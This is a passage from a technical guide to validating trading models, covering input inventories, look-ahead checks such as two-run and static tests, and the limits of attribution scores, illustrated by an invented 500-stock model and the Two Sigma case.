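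Two Sigma's live trading models read parameters from a database that many employees could change. Staff had reported the weakness, and the SEC said the firm took four years to address it, according to Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says*. In a January 2025 order against the firm, the SEC found that an employee made unapproved changes to 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Some clients' investments earned about $165 million less than they would have otherwise, while others gained more than $400 million. Two Sigma settled without admitting or denying the findings, agreeing to pay $90 million in penalties in addition to repaying clients.

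The claims against Jian Wu, the former developer, are still allegations. The SEC filed a civil case in September 2025, seeking repayment of the alleged gains with interest, a penalty and an order barring Wu from working with investment advisers. Federal prosecutors announced an indictment the same day, with one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that Wu obtained approval for models and then secretly changed their parameters. The indictment also alleges that Wu tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, received about $23 million in inflated pay, and made further changes to hide the earlier ones.

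Wu denied responsibility for the losses in a December 2023 court filing, almost two years before the charges. Wu blamed "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions by the firm, and said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. Prosecutors called Wu a fugitive when they announced the indictment. There appears to have been no public report of an arrest, plea or trial by early December 2026.

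Whoever is right about Wu's conduct, a list naming "the parameter database" as an input would have stayed accurate without revealing the changes. The inventory also needed to include the approved values and the names of everyone who could alter them. A firm that investigates only unexpected losses would miss altered parameters in accounts that are doing well.

Signed approvals are not enough if the list of sources behind them is incomplete. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release check that verified who had signed each test result, which versions it covered and whether it had expired. The check stopped eight of nine simulated faults and manipulations but missed a change to an undeclared source.

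### Pretrained weights, other models and the network

A digest can also show which copy of a pretrained model the system loaded. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) warned that reusing pretrained parameters adds dependencies on data and on outside models that may change. If the firm sends its headlines to a model on another company's computers, it cannot compute a digest of the weights. It can still save every answer with the version name the provider reports, though the provider might change the model without changing the name.

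Neither record shows what the model learned. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* finds that existing lineage systems give little insight into how individual examples shape training. The inventory should therefore state the model's training cutoff (the date its training data ends) and mark its remembered facts as unknown until someone tests for them.

Outputs of other models are easy to miss because they often look like ordinary columns. Sculley and colleagues called systems that read a model's predictions without its owners' knowledge "undeclared consumers". *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in current AI systems, where internal teams reuse components without registering them. If every system must use its own login to read a model's predictions, the access log shows which systems read them. For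 each model whose predictions the trading system reads, the validator also has to list that model's inputs, since a change in any of them could alter the trades.

Correcting one model can harm another that depends on it. Suppose a risk model has always overestimated volatility by 10%, and a trading model learned its rules from those estimates. When the risk team fixes the error, the trades change even though nobody has touched the trading model. Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping a frozen copy of such a signal until someone has checked the new version, although this means using older information. They also describe how two firms' stock-prediction models can influence each other through their trades. Access logs would not reveal this link, because each model reads only market prices, which the other's trades have helped to move.

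A firewall log lists the network addresses a program contacted and when. If the connection was encrypted, the log usually doesn't show which page the program opened or what it received. Disconnecting the program from the network prevents new downloads, but the program can still read previously downloaded files unless the validator clears them. For trading agents that choose their own searches, the validator also needs a log of each query and its result.

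### The inventory for the 500-stock model

In the invented example, the validator asks the builders about the items missing from their original list, and they add the list of 500 companies, the settings file, the fitted trading model and the language model's weights. The validator then turns on file and database logging and replays one trading day. The program opens one file that is still not on the builders' list, a table of sector weights in a shared folder. An abandoned version of the model used the table, and a line in the settings file still points to it.

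| Source | Declared? | Who can change it | Evidence from the replay | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and volumes | Yes | Data vendor, data team | Query log lists the columns | Which old values the vendor has restated |
| Headlines | Yes | News vendor, data team | Query log lists the columns | Whether the time stamps are accurate |
| List of 500 companies | Added on request | Data team | File log | Whether past lists include failed companies |
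| Derived features | Yes, through the price data | Builders | Dataset-level lineage | Whether any average uses later days |
| Settings file | Added on request | Three builders | File log; digest matches the approved copy | Why it still points to the sector table |
| **Sector-weight table** | **No** | **Anyone in the research department** | **File log; blocking it changed four of the 50 purchases** | **Who last edited it** |
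| Fitted trading model | Added on request | Two builders | File log; digest matches the approved copy | How much weight it puts on each feature |
| Language model's weights | Added on request | Outside company, builders | File log; digest matches the supplied copy | Which outcomes it remembers |
| Other models' outputs | Yes, headline scores only | Builders | Lineage record; no others in the query log | Whether vendor fields contain model estimates |
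| Network | No access declared | System administrators | No attempted connections | Whether other days would trigger one |

Two ordinary runs of that day gave identical orders. The validator then blocked the sector-weight table. The program finished without an error because it treats a missing table as all zeros, but four energy companies dropped out of the purchases. The table had added 0.05 to the score of every energy stock, enough to lift those four into the top 50.

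## Checking the data pipeline for forbidden information

The inventory for the invented 500-stock model didn't show which old values the data vendor has restated or whether any average uses later days. Both questions concern the pipeline, the code that turns raw data into features. A list of sources isn't enough to answer them, because a permitted source can supply a value that wasn't yet available on the simulated date. The validator has to check the dates attached to each value and then test how the code uses them.

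### Two dates for every figure

Every figure has a reference time, which is the date or period it describes, and an availability, which is when someone could first read it. Xavier Fonseca builds *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* on this distinction. Suppose the builders of the invented model add company earnings to its declared inputs, and one company reports its first quarter twice:

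| Version | Reference time | Availability | Earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original report | January to March | 28 April | $1.20 |
| Restatement | January to March | 10 August | $0.90 |

A simulated decision on 15 May should use $1.20. If the database keeps only the latest version, the simulation uses $0.90 and marks the stock down almost three months before the revision was published. A check that compares the reference time with the decision date misses this error because the reference time is in March, before the decision.

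Point-in-time data prevent this error by keeping both versions. S&P Capital IQ's *Point-In-Time vs. Lagged Fundamentals* (2015) describes a database that gives each figure two dates, the end of the fiscal period and the day of its public release. The pipeline can then make an as-of read, which returns the latest version available by a given date. Integrity Research's *Importance of Point-in-Time for Alternative Data* describes a real case similar to the invented one, in which the Chinese telecoms company ZTE restated its results for the first quarter of 2018 in July of that year to report a net loss.

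A common workaround is to delay all financial statements by a fixed period. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026), a study of a trading system, assumes that each statement becomes usable 60 days after the period ends. In the invented example, that date is 30 May. The simulation would omit the original report for a month after its publication, then use the restated figure 72 days too early. S&P Global reports that backtests on point-in-time data differ significantly from backtests on delayed data, but it sells point-in-time data and so has an interest in that finding.

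Some official sources preserve the original figures. The SEC's *Financial Statement Data Sets* present American company accounts as filed. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) rebuilds its benchmark forecasts from the versions of FRED-MD, a monthly database of American economic statistics, that were current at each forecast date. It then compares them with forecasts from the latest version, using the same predictors in both, so that any difference comes from the revisions. A validator can run the same comparison on a trading model.

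Reference time and availability can also differ within a single day. A day's closing price and trading volume carry the same date as its opening price, but nobody knows them at the open. Zhang and colleagues ran a backtest that used the full day's data to buy at that morning's open. This added 21.65 to the ridge regression's Sharpe ratio on American stocks, slightly more than centred averages had added. It also added 5.41 to the simple momentum rule's Sharpe ratio, which centred averages had not affected.

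### A definition based on two runs

Let P be everything the model may use at the decision date and F everything it may not. The pipeline satisfies non-interference if, for every P and any two versions F and F′ of the forbidden data,

f(P, F) = f(P, F′)

where f gives the decisions. In other words, if two datasets agree on everything permitted at the decision date, the decisions must agree too. For the earnings example, imagine one dataset in which the company restates its earnings to $0.90 in August and another in which it restates them to $1.50. Both contain the original $1.20 and are otherwise identical, so the orders on 15 May must be the same. A pipeline that reads the restated figure can produce different orders and so violates the definition.

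Computer scientists devised non-interference to protect secrets. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, trace it to Goguen and Meseguer, who required that a system behave identically towards untrusted users whatever its sensitive inputs. Fonseca's adaptation replaces the secret with data from after the decision date. A validator can also put a forbidden source in F, whatever its dates. For example, if a misconfigured subscription delivers headlines before their release, two datasets that differ only in those early headlines must lead to the same orders.

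Tschantz and colleagues proved that interference exists exactly when changing the protected input can have a causal effect on the output while the other inputs stay fixed. Non-interference therefore rules out dependence, as the first section defined it, for everything in F at once. They also proved that no analysis can soundly detect interference in a system whose code the analyst can't see and whose inputs the analyst barely controls. For those systems they recommend experiments with significance tests, which could suit a component that an outside company runs.

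The test can miss forbidden information that entered the data before the point where the test starts. If the vendor calculated a permitted column from forbidden data, and the validator treats the finished column as part of P, both datasets will contain the same contaminated column and the model's decisions will match. The validator should therefore start from the rawest data available.

### Running the pipeline twice

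The definition translates directly into a test:

1. Choose a decision date, run the whole pipeline and save the orders.
2. Change the values that became available after that date, leaving earlier ones alone.
3. Run the pipeline again and compare the orders.

If the orders differ but repeated runs on unchanged data agree, later information has affected the decision. The validator then repeats the test for other dates. To check for a forbidden source, the validator changes that source in step 2.

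Zhang and colleagues used this test to show that the ridge regression with centred averages depended on future data. Altering that data moved its scores for 2024 by 3.06 on American stocks and 2.41 on Chinese stocks, in normalised units. They also tested the backtest that used the full day's data to buy at the open. When they replaced the day's high, low, close and volume with values known at the open, its Sharpe ratio fell by about 35 on American stocks and 20 on Chinese stocks. The properly timed version, which trades the next morning and is allowed to use those fields, changed only mildly.

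The second run has to refit the model as well as make new forecasts. In *Adjustment-Anchor Dependence in Formulaic Alpha Languages*, Tu, Xiang and Huang (2026) studied software that searches for stock-ranking formulas and found an error in a public dataset's list of index members. The error affected at most 0.1% of the daily stock records used in the search, but correcting it changed which formulas the search produced. Re-scoring the old formulas on the corrected data, without repeating the search, understated the effect.

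### Recomputing over different windows

*Causify DataFlow* (Saggese and Smith, 2025) describes a test that changes how much history the pipeline receives without altering any values. It relies on the fact that many properly timed calculations need only a fixed amount of past data, such as 21 days for a 21-day average.

1. Run the pipeline on the full history and save the results.
2. Cut the history into windows of various lengths, each at least as long as the stretch the calculation needs.
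3. Recompute the results for each window, supplying the window before it as background.
4. Compare them with the saved results, which should match apart from rounding.

A 21-day average centred on the decision date fails this test because the ten later days are missing on the last day of a window, so the result can't match the full run. The test can also expose a common mistake in Python code, which is writing `shift(-1)`, which fetches tomorrow's price, instead of `shift(1)`, which fetches yesterday's. A mismatch doesn't prove look-ahead, because the calculation may need a longer history than its builders stated, or may use random numbers or an unlisted source.

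The restated earnings figure passes the test because the database stores $0.90 in the row for the first quarter, so every window that includes that row produces the same wrong result.

### Checking the code without running it

Static checking examines the code and doesn't run it. At each step, Fonseca's checker works out a limit, meaning the latest availability of anything that could influence the result:

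- A stored value has the availability in its record.
- A calculation on several values has the latest availability among them.
- An as-of read for 15 May has a limit of 15 May, because it can't return later versions.
- Relabelling a value with an earlier date leaves its limit unchanged.

The checker accepts a decision only if the limit is no later than the decision date. In the earnings example, a score that combines the closing price on 15 May with the restated earnings has a limit of 10 August, so the checker rejects it. If the builders replace the restated earnings with an as-of read, the limit becomes 15 May and the checker accepts the score for an order placed after the close.

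Bai and Bian (2026), in *QBX*, apply a similar method to trading formulas. For each value, their checker records how many days after the value's date it becomes known. It records −7 for a forecast published today for a date seven days ahead. Moving that forecast back seven days gives 0, which the checker allows. Moving an ordinary closing price back seven days gives +7, which it rejects.

The checker rejected all six formulas in which the researchers had planted look-ahead. Comparing results from the training and test periods caught none of them, because look-ahead can improve both. Of 1,151 formulas written by language models, two (0.17%) used future data. Public formula-search programs had rates of 0.10% to 0.20%. A whole pipeline has more places for a leak than a formula does, so a trading firm's rate could well be higher.

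### Why no checker can settle every case

Fonseca argues that no program can determine, for every pipeline, whether it is free of look-ahead. The argument rests on the halting problem, the result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

No checker can correctly decide, for every data pipeline, whether it uses future data. For any program M, we can build a pipeline that runs one more step of M each trading day. If M has stopped by that day, the pipeline marks tomorrow's price as available today and uses it in the decision. Otherwise it leaves that price out. The pipeline therefore uses future data if and only if M eventually stops, so a checker that worked on every pipeline would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

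A two-run test can prove that a pipeline leaks, but not that it is free of leaks. A long enough search will find a date and two datasets that prove a leak if one exists, but if none exists, the search may continue forever without an answer.

Fonseca's checker works only on pipelines in which the time a value becomes available never depends on the contents of the data. That time may be set by a publication schedule, a fixed delay, or the earliest or latest of several dates. For example, a pipeline may treat accounts as available on their filing date, but it may not bring that date forward whenever the share price exceeds $100. The restriction still permits rolling averages, running totals, conversion of minute data to daily data, joins between tables, as-of reads and searches with a date limit.

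For these pipelines, checking time grows in proportion to the number of steps if the rules for combining dates are simple. Fonseca timed the checker on pipelines of 10 to 100,000 steps and found that the time grew as the number of steps to the power 1.023, so doubling the steps multiplied the time by about 2.03. Deeply nested combinations of earliest and latest dates took disproportionately longer to check, but they are rarely needed in ordinary pipelines.

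If the dates are correct, any pipeline the checker accepts is free of look-ahead. The restricted class still allows a calculation to contain a condition such as "if M has stopped, use tomorrow's price; otherwise use zero", so the halting problem remains. The checker avoids this problem by assuming that any value passed to a calculation might affect the result, so it also rejects some pipelines that don't leak.

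### The test on 33 planted leaks

Fonseca compared the three methods on 53 small pipelines, 33 with planted leaks and 20 without.

| Method | Leaks missed, out of 33 | False alarms, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Static checker | 0 | 15 |
| Two-run test | 18 | 0 |
| Window test | 33 | 0 |

Fonseca designed the leaks to evade tests that compare outputs, so the table shows that such leaks exist but doesn't estimate how common they are. Some leaks occurred only on dates that the two-run test did not sample. Others depended only on whether a future value was above or below a threshold, and the test's standard alteration did not move the value across it. For example, a rule that sells when next quarter's earnings are negative would not react to a change from $1.20 to $1.50. In a third group, the code relabelled future data with a permitted date, and the output did not change under the test. Sampling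 more dates and making larger, more varied changes would find more of these leaks but could not rule out the rest.

The window test compares outputs from shifted stretches of the same data. If a future value is in every window, or has no visible effect in the windows compared, the outputs agree and the test misses the leak. The test missed all 33 of 33 leaks because they were built to exploit such gaps, but it can still find a centred average with little computation.

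Fonseca also tried the checker on pipelines built from licensed market data. It accepted all four clean versions and rejected all five leaky ones, including one that read restated accounts. A separate two-run test confirmed four of the five leaks but missed one in weekly data, because the publication delay was too short to change which row the pipeline selected on any sampled date.

The 15 false alarms came from pipelines that subtracted a future value from itself or passed it to a calculation that ignored it. Someone has to investigate each rejection, then rewrite the code or mark it as safe by hand, and a mistaken mark would let a real leak through. This could take a lot of work when leaks are rare. If 17 formulas in 10,000 leak, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 100 false alarms alongside the 17 real ones. Ordinary formulas may cause far fewer false alarms, since Bai and Bian's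 checker agreed with their running pipeline on all 3,628 formulas they assessed with both.

Translating the pipeline may be the larger difficulty. Fonseca's guarantee covers pipelines written in a small special-purpose language, while trading firms mostly write theirs in general-purpose languages such as Python. A firm would have to rewrite its pipeline in the special-purpose language or build a model of it there, and a guarantee about the model would apply to the real code only if the two matched.

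### Language models as code reviewers

A language model can review ordinary Python code without translation, but it gives no guarantee and may raise many false alarms. Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, built 48 pairs of artificial backtests, one flawed and one clean, that differed in one detail. When asked an open question about the code, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash detected 35 of the 48 flawed versions but also wrongly flagged 45 of the 48 clean ones. It found only one of the six flaws in which preparation steps used the full sample.

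When the prompt listed the possible flaws and warned that clean code was common, the same model found every flaw and raised no false alarms. GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, also found every flaw with that prompt but flagged 38 of the 48 clean versions. A firm that wants to use a language model as a reviewer should therefore test it on clean code as well as planted flaws. *FINCOSMOS* uses programs instead of language models to check the backtests that agents deliver.

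### Errors in the dates themselves

The static checker and the two-run test depend on the recorded availability dates. If the vendor's file lists the restated earnings as available on 28 April, the checker accepts them and the two-run test does not alter them.

This can easily happen with restated share prices. In some public datasets, a later split or dividend rescales the stored price for a day in 2015 but leaves its date unchanged. Tu and colleagues point out that such a price passes Fonseca's check. They propose testing how a later split would affect a formula by dividing all of a stock's past prices by a constant, multiplying its past volumes by the same constant, and seeing whether the formula's value changes. Today's price divided by the price 20 days ago stays the same because the constant cancels, but a ranking of stocks by price can change.

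Tu and colleagues built a static checker for this problem and tested it on Chinese shares. They scored each formula by the correlation between the values it gave to stocks and those stocks' returns over the next 20 days, averaged over all days. Formulas from five published search methods scored 0.005 higher on the rescaled history than on a history adjusted only up to a cutoff date, a difference of about 14% of their total score. For formulas that passed the checker, the average difference was about −0.001. Tu and colleagues detected no loss of accuracy from restricting the search to approved formulas, but their experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.017 or more. Typical scores were 0.03 to 0.04, so they could have missed a considerable loss.

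Membership lists can contain future information too. *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2008) simulates investing equally, from January 2001, in the 500 companies that were in the S&P 500 at the end of 2006. This portfolio returned 6.4% a year, and the paper reports a large gap between it and a portfolio chosen from the list available at the start. For this reason, Bai and Bian include index membership, data revisions, company events such as splits, and irregular time stamps among the things their checker has to take as given.

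A pipeline that passes these checks once may fail them later. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026), a study of electricity-market data, found that a rule for selecting weather forecasts could abruptly start or stop leaking future information when the clocks changed or a vendor altered its processing. A firm therefore needs to repeat the checks after such changes and compare recorded availability times with when live data arrive.

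### Information already inside a model or index

Certified code can still call a component that contains later information. For example, the weights of a language model that scores headlines may encode the outcome of an old takeover. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) describes this bias as invisible to audits of the data pipeline. A two-run test misses it because changing future prices doesn't change the weights, and a static checker that treats the language model as an ordinary calculation checks only the headlines passed to it.

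A cautious validator could record the model's weights as data that became available on its training cutoff date. The checker would then reject every simulated decision dated before the cutoff that used the model, even if the weights encoded nothing relevant. Fonseca leaves the treatment of training cutoffs to future work. For search tools, the checker can reject a query that has no date limit, but it can't detect text that someone later added to an index entry dated before the decision.

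## Ranking inputs with attribution scores

An input column can pass every date check and still influence a model in ways the model's builders did not intend. To see which columns matter most, validators often use attribution scores, which divide a model's output or accuracy among its inputs. The common scores measure different things, and they often disagree when columns are correlated, as financial columns usually are.

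### Four common scores

Tree-based importance applies to models made of decision trees, which reach a forecast through a series of questions such as "did the stock fall by more than 3% yesterday?" The training software picks each question to reduce error on the training data as much as possible. A column's score is the total error reduction from the questions that use it. Neupane and Griva (2025), in *An extreme Gradient Boosting (XGBoost) Trees approach*, warn that correlated columns and columns with many distinct values distort this score, which also reflects only the training data.

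Permutation importance is the loss of accuracy when a tester scrambles one column. The tester shuffles column j among the rows, so that each row gets a value from some other stock or day, and runs the model again without refitting it:

I_j = (average error with column j shuffled) − (average error with the real data)

Permutation importance works for any model and on data from after the training period. However, it measures how much an input contributes to accuracy, not how much it influences the forecasts. Suppose a model adds half of a random series with no predictive value to an otherwise good forecast. Shuffling the series replaces noise with other noise, so the average error stays the same and the score is zero, even though the series moves every forecast and may change the trades. A validator looking for inputs that affect the model's output should also record how far shuffling moves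 the forecasts.

Shapley values usually divide a single forecast among the columns. Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to share out what a group of players earns together. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the columns in the set S have their real values. With p columns in total, the Shapley value of column i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out column i, and |S| is the number of columns in S. The second bracket is what column i adds to S. The first bracket weights the sets so that the sum is column i's average contribution over every order in which the columns could be added.

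Suppose a model scores a stock at 0 with neither prices nor headlines, 0.2 with prices alone, 0.1 with headlines alone and 0.5 with both. Prices add 0.2 if they are added first and 0.4 if they are added second, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.3. Headlines add 0.1 or 0.3, so their Shapley value is 0.2. The two values add up to the score with both inputs, 0.5.

Most models can't run with a column missing, so the software has to fill in substitute values. SHAP, a widely used method for computing Shapley values, often draws these from the training data. If the columns are correlated, this can create impossible cases, such as a huge price move on a day without trades, and the score then depends partly on how the model handles those cases.

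Integrated gradients suit models whose output changes smoothly, such as neural networks. The software starts from a baseline case b and moves in a straight line to the actual case x, adding up the model's sensitivity to each column on the way:

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα

The choice of baseline can greatly change the attribution scores. A model that computes x₁ × x₂ outputs 6 for the input (2, 3). With a baseline of (0, 0), each column gets a score of 3. With a baseline of (0, 3), the first column gets all 6.

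### Two columns with the same information

Suppose columns A and B are identical, with average zero and variance 1, and the return to forecast is A plus independent noise. The fitted model gives each column a weight of 0.5. Three reasonable tests of A's importance give three different answers:

| Test | Rise in average squared error | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle A alone | 0.5 | The forecast moves by half the gap between two independent values: 0.25 × (1 + 1) |
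| Shuffle A and B together, keeping them equal | 2 | The forecast moves by the whole gap: 1 + 1 |
| Drop A and refit the model | 0 | B takes over with a weight of 1 |

The 0.5 measures the damage if A's feed delivered wrong values while B's kept working. The 2 measures how much the model relies on the information both columns carry. The 0 means the builders could do without A, but the present model still uses it, so its forecasts would suffer if A's feed failed.

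Single-column scores shrink quickly as the number of copies grows. If k identical columns each have weight 1/k, shuffling one raises the error by 2/k². With ten copies, each scores 0.02, although shuffling all ten together still raises the error by 2. A source that reaches the model through many columns can therefore rank near the bottom.

The equal weights in this example are also arbitrary. Any two weights that add up to 1 produce the same forecasts as long as A and B are identical. If training had put all the weight on A, shuffling would give A a score of 2 and B a score of 0.

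Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if retraining can produce equally good models that rank two columns in opposite orders, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches each model, a stable one stays the same after retraining, and a complete one puts one column of every pair above the other. Because a faithful ranking has to change between these models, a stable ranking must either tie the two columns or be wrong about some of the models.

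The SHAP ranking of correlated columns can change when a model is retrained with a different random seed. One study measured how common this is by training 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the seed. In 68% of the datasets, at least one correlated pair appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. Correlation alone was not enough to cause this. In data on 32,581 loans, borrowers' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much.

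Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attribution scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. On one credit dataset, this cut how often a pair of inputs swapped ranks from 40% to zero. But the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, and a validator has to judge the model that places the orders.

Rankings also disagree on real financial data. Neupane and Griva trained a model to recognise unlawful trades among 3,984 share transactions by company insiders, half of them unlawful. They ranked the columns in three ways:

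| Method | Columns at or near the top |
|---|---|
| Tree-based importance | Return on assets, total volatility |
| Permutation importance, all columns | Debt to equity, excess returns, price to operating earnings |
| Permutation importance, one column from each correlated group | Market beta (sensitivity to the overall market), return, price to operating earnings, whether the insider is a director |

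The model was about 99% accurate with all 110 columns, so its high accuracy did not show which columns mattered. Neupane and Griva consider the third ranking the most reliable, but it covers only the columns they kept, so it can't show which column in a correlated group the full model relies on.

Even if several methods agree, they may all be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares scores for features inside a language model with the measured effects of changing those features. In one part of the model, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and a third method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but matched the measured effects poorly. The scores were also much better at locating a sentiment signal that the researchers had inserted than one they had deleted, for which the results were close to chance.

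### When a score is no better than a guess

A validator may want to know whether a small change in one column would alter the model's output for a particular stock. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that Shapley values and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing at such questions. Their proof uses two properties that both methods have:

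- **Completeness:** the scores of all the columns add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline data.
- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up a separate function of each column, a column's score depends only on its own function.

The proof also requires that the column can vary around its present value and that some baseline data lie outside the small range in question. The class of possible models must be rich enough to behave in any chosen way inside that range while being piecewise linear outside it. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition.

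If a model's only input is trading volume, completeness requires the score for volume to equal today's output minus the average output on the baseline data. Suppose the output is 1 today, would stay at 1 if volume changed slightly, and averages 0 on the baseline data. The score is 1, although small changes in volume do nothing. A second model might react sharply to small changes but give its average output today, so its score is 0. The score compares today with distant baseline cases, so it reveals little about the effect of a small change.

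"No better than guessing" has an exact meaning here. Take any rule that uses the scores to decide whether a model depends on a column. Its sensitivity is the probability that it flags a model that does depend on the column, and its specificity is the probability that it clears one that doesn't, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

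A rule that ignored the scores and flagged 90% of models at random would have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 10%. No rule that uses the scores can guarantee a better combination.

Because this is a worst-case result, models trained on real data might be easier to interpret. The researchers therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case in question sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The theorem doesn't cover plain linear models, for which all these methods recover the correct answer.

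*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes models for which SHAP assigns importance to irrelevant inputs or ranks them above relevant ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the question precisely and then run the model on changed inputs. Suppose a change counts if it moves the output by at least ε, the column can move by up to δ, and the output never changes faster than L times the input. Trying n random values of one column then detects a dependence with probability of at least

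1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and raises no false alarms. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a probability of 92%. The cost rises steeply when several columns have to change together, and ten columns need roughly 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%. The guarantee also requires a known limit L, which tree-based models lack because their output jumps.

### Models with planted faults

To test whether explanations reveal a shortcut, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such models for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether each model relied on the artefact, they added it to new images. They counted a model as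 reliant if this moved more than 85% of the images into the marked class, and as clean if it moved fewer than 10%.

The researchers made heatmaps showing the attribution score of each pixel and measured how closely they matched an ideal map that highlighted only the artefact. A similarity score of 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. For models that relied on the tag, four methods had similarity scores between 0.65 and 0.81 on hand X-rays that contained it, so these methods could confirm a visible shortcut that the tester already suspected. They performed poorly on the blur even when the tester knew about it.

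The same methods also produced false positives. When clean models received tagged images, the heatmaps matched the ideal map with scores of 0.41 to 0.81, although these models did not use the tag. For dog photographs, every method scored above 0.7.

Two hundred people then rated models from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Participants who weren't warned about possible artefacts gave the models that relied on them a median rating of 3 with any of three types of explanation, and 4 with no explanation. Among participants who were warned, only those using a method that tests for named concepts clearly rejected these models, with a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings carry over to time series.

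Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain useful evidence that people fail to see. For each image artefact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, then trained a classifier to identify a model's group from its explanations. With integrated gradients, the classifier was 72% to 83% accurate for unseen models on one set of simple images and 99% to 100% accurate on another, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it was at least 98% accurate even for images that lacked the artefact and belonged to an unaffected class.

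The two results are compatible because Cardozo and colleagues' classifier learned from dozens of models with the same artefact it later had to detect, while a validator looking for an unknown shortcut has no such examples. A trading firm could train copies of its model with and without a known leak, such as centred averages, but the detector might recognise only leaks of that kind.

In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) looked for a single time point with an unusually large influence, a method that needs no example models. They added a spike to the first point of every training series in one class, then trained neural networks on 24 datasets where this harmed performance on new data. For each class, they averaged the gradient of the model's error at each time point, took absolute values, and divided the largest by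 the total. They treated a result above 0.15 as a sign of a shortcut.

The test found the affected class in 19 of the 24 datasets and raised no alarms on the 24 models trained without spikes. However, one of those clean models scored 0.146, so the test may raise false alarms on new data. On the only share-price dataset, the test correctly raised an alarm but scored the class without the spike higher (0.257) than the class with it (0.199). The test would probably also miss a dependence spread over many days, since no single point would stand out.

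### From forecasts to portfolio results

A column can have a large effect on forecasts but little on profits. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) divides a portfolio's performance among broad components such as investment styles. Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026), in *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*, do this for each column of a machine-learning model. They multiply column i by a factor λ_i, which is normally 1, and define its score for a portfolio result Q as

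φ_i(Q) = ∂Q/∂λ_i, measured with every factor at 1

This is the rate at which Q would change if the column's values became slightly larger. They start with SHAP scores for the portfolio weights and follow the effect through turnover (the amount traded) and returns to the Sharpe ratio. For the return after trading costs, the score is

φ_i(net return) = φ_i(gross return) − c × φ_i(turnover)

where c is the cost per unit of turnover, set at 5 basis points. A column that adds 0.8 basis points to the daily gross return but 0.2 to turnover costs 1 basis point in trading, so its net score is −0.2. Liang and colleagues found real columns with this pattern, which helped the Sharpe ratio before costs and hurt it afterwards.

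In tests on daily trading from 2006 to 2024, the method's scores for the Sharpe ratio had a correlation of about 0.76 with directly estimated Shapley values for a tree-based model and 0.90 for a neural network. But only about 10% of the scores for a given column and year were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 5%, so a single year's ranking by profit is mostly noise.

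The scores became more useful when averaged over time. Liang and colleagues used past scores to strengthen some columns and weaken others without retraining the model. This raised the neural network's Sharpe ratio after costs from 0.58 to 0.83, mainly by halving turnover. The same procedure could make a leak worse, because a column that contains future returns would score very well in the backtest and so be strengthened.

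The method also needs portfolio weights that change smoothly. The invented 500-stock model buys the 50 highest-scoring stocks, so a slight change in a column affects the portfolio only if it pushes a stock across the cutoff. A validator would instead have to recompute the whole portfolio with the column changed.

### Sources missing from the list

Attribution software can divide credit only among the columns it receives. In the hypothetical 500-stock model, the forgotten sector-weight table adds 0.05 to the score of every energy stock. If the software varies only an energy stock's prices, volumes and headlines, the table stays fixed. The extra 0.05 then appears in both the actual output and every comparison output, so it cancels out. The Shapley values still add up exactly to the difference between the actual output and the average comparison output, so they don't reveal that an input is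 missing.

If the validator has only a log of past forecasts, a declared column may get the credit for a missing one. The earlier example with a consumer survey and a lorry count gave the forecast (1/6)S + (4/6)U. Suppose the validator knows only about the survey S and fits a straight line from it to the logged forecasts. The slope is their covariance divided by the variance of S:

(1/6 × 2 + 4/6 × 1) / 2 = 1/2

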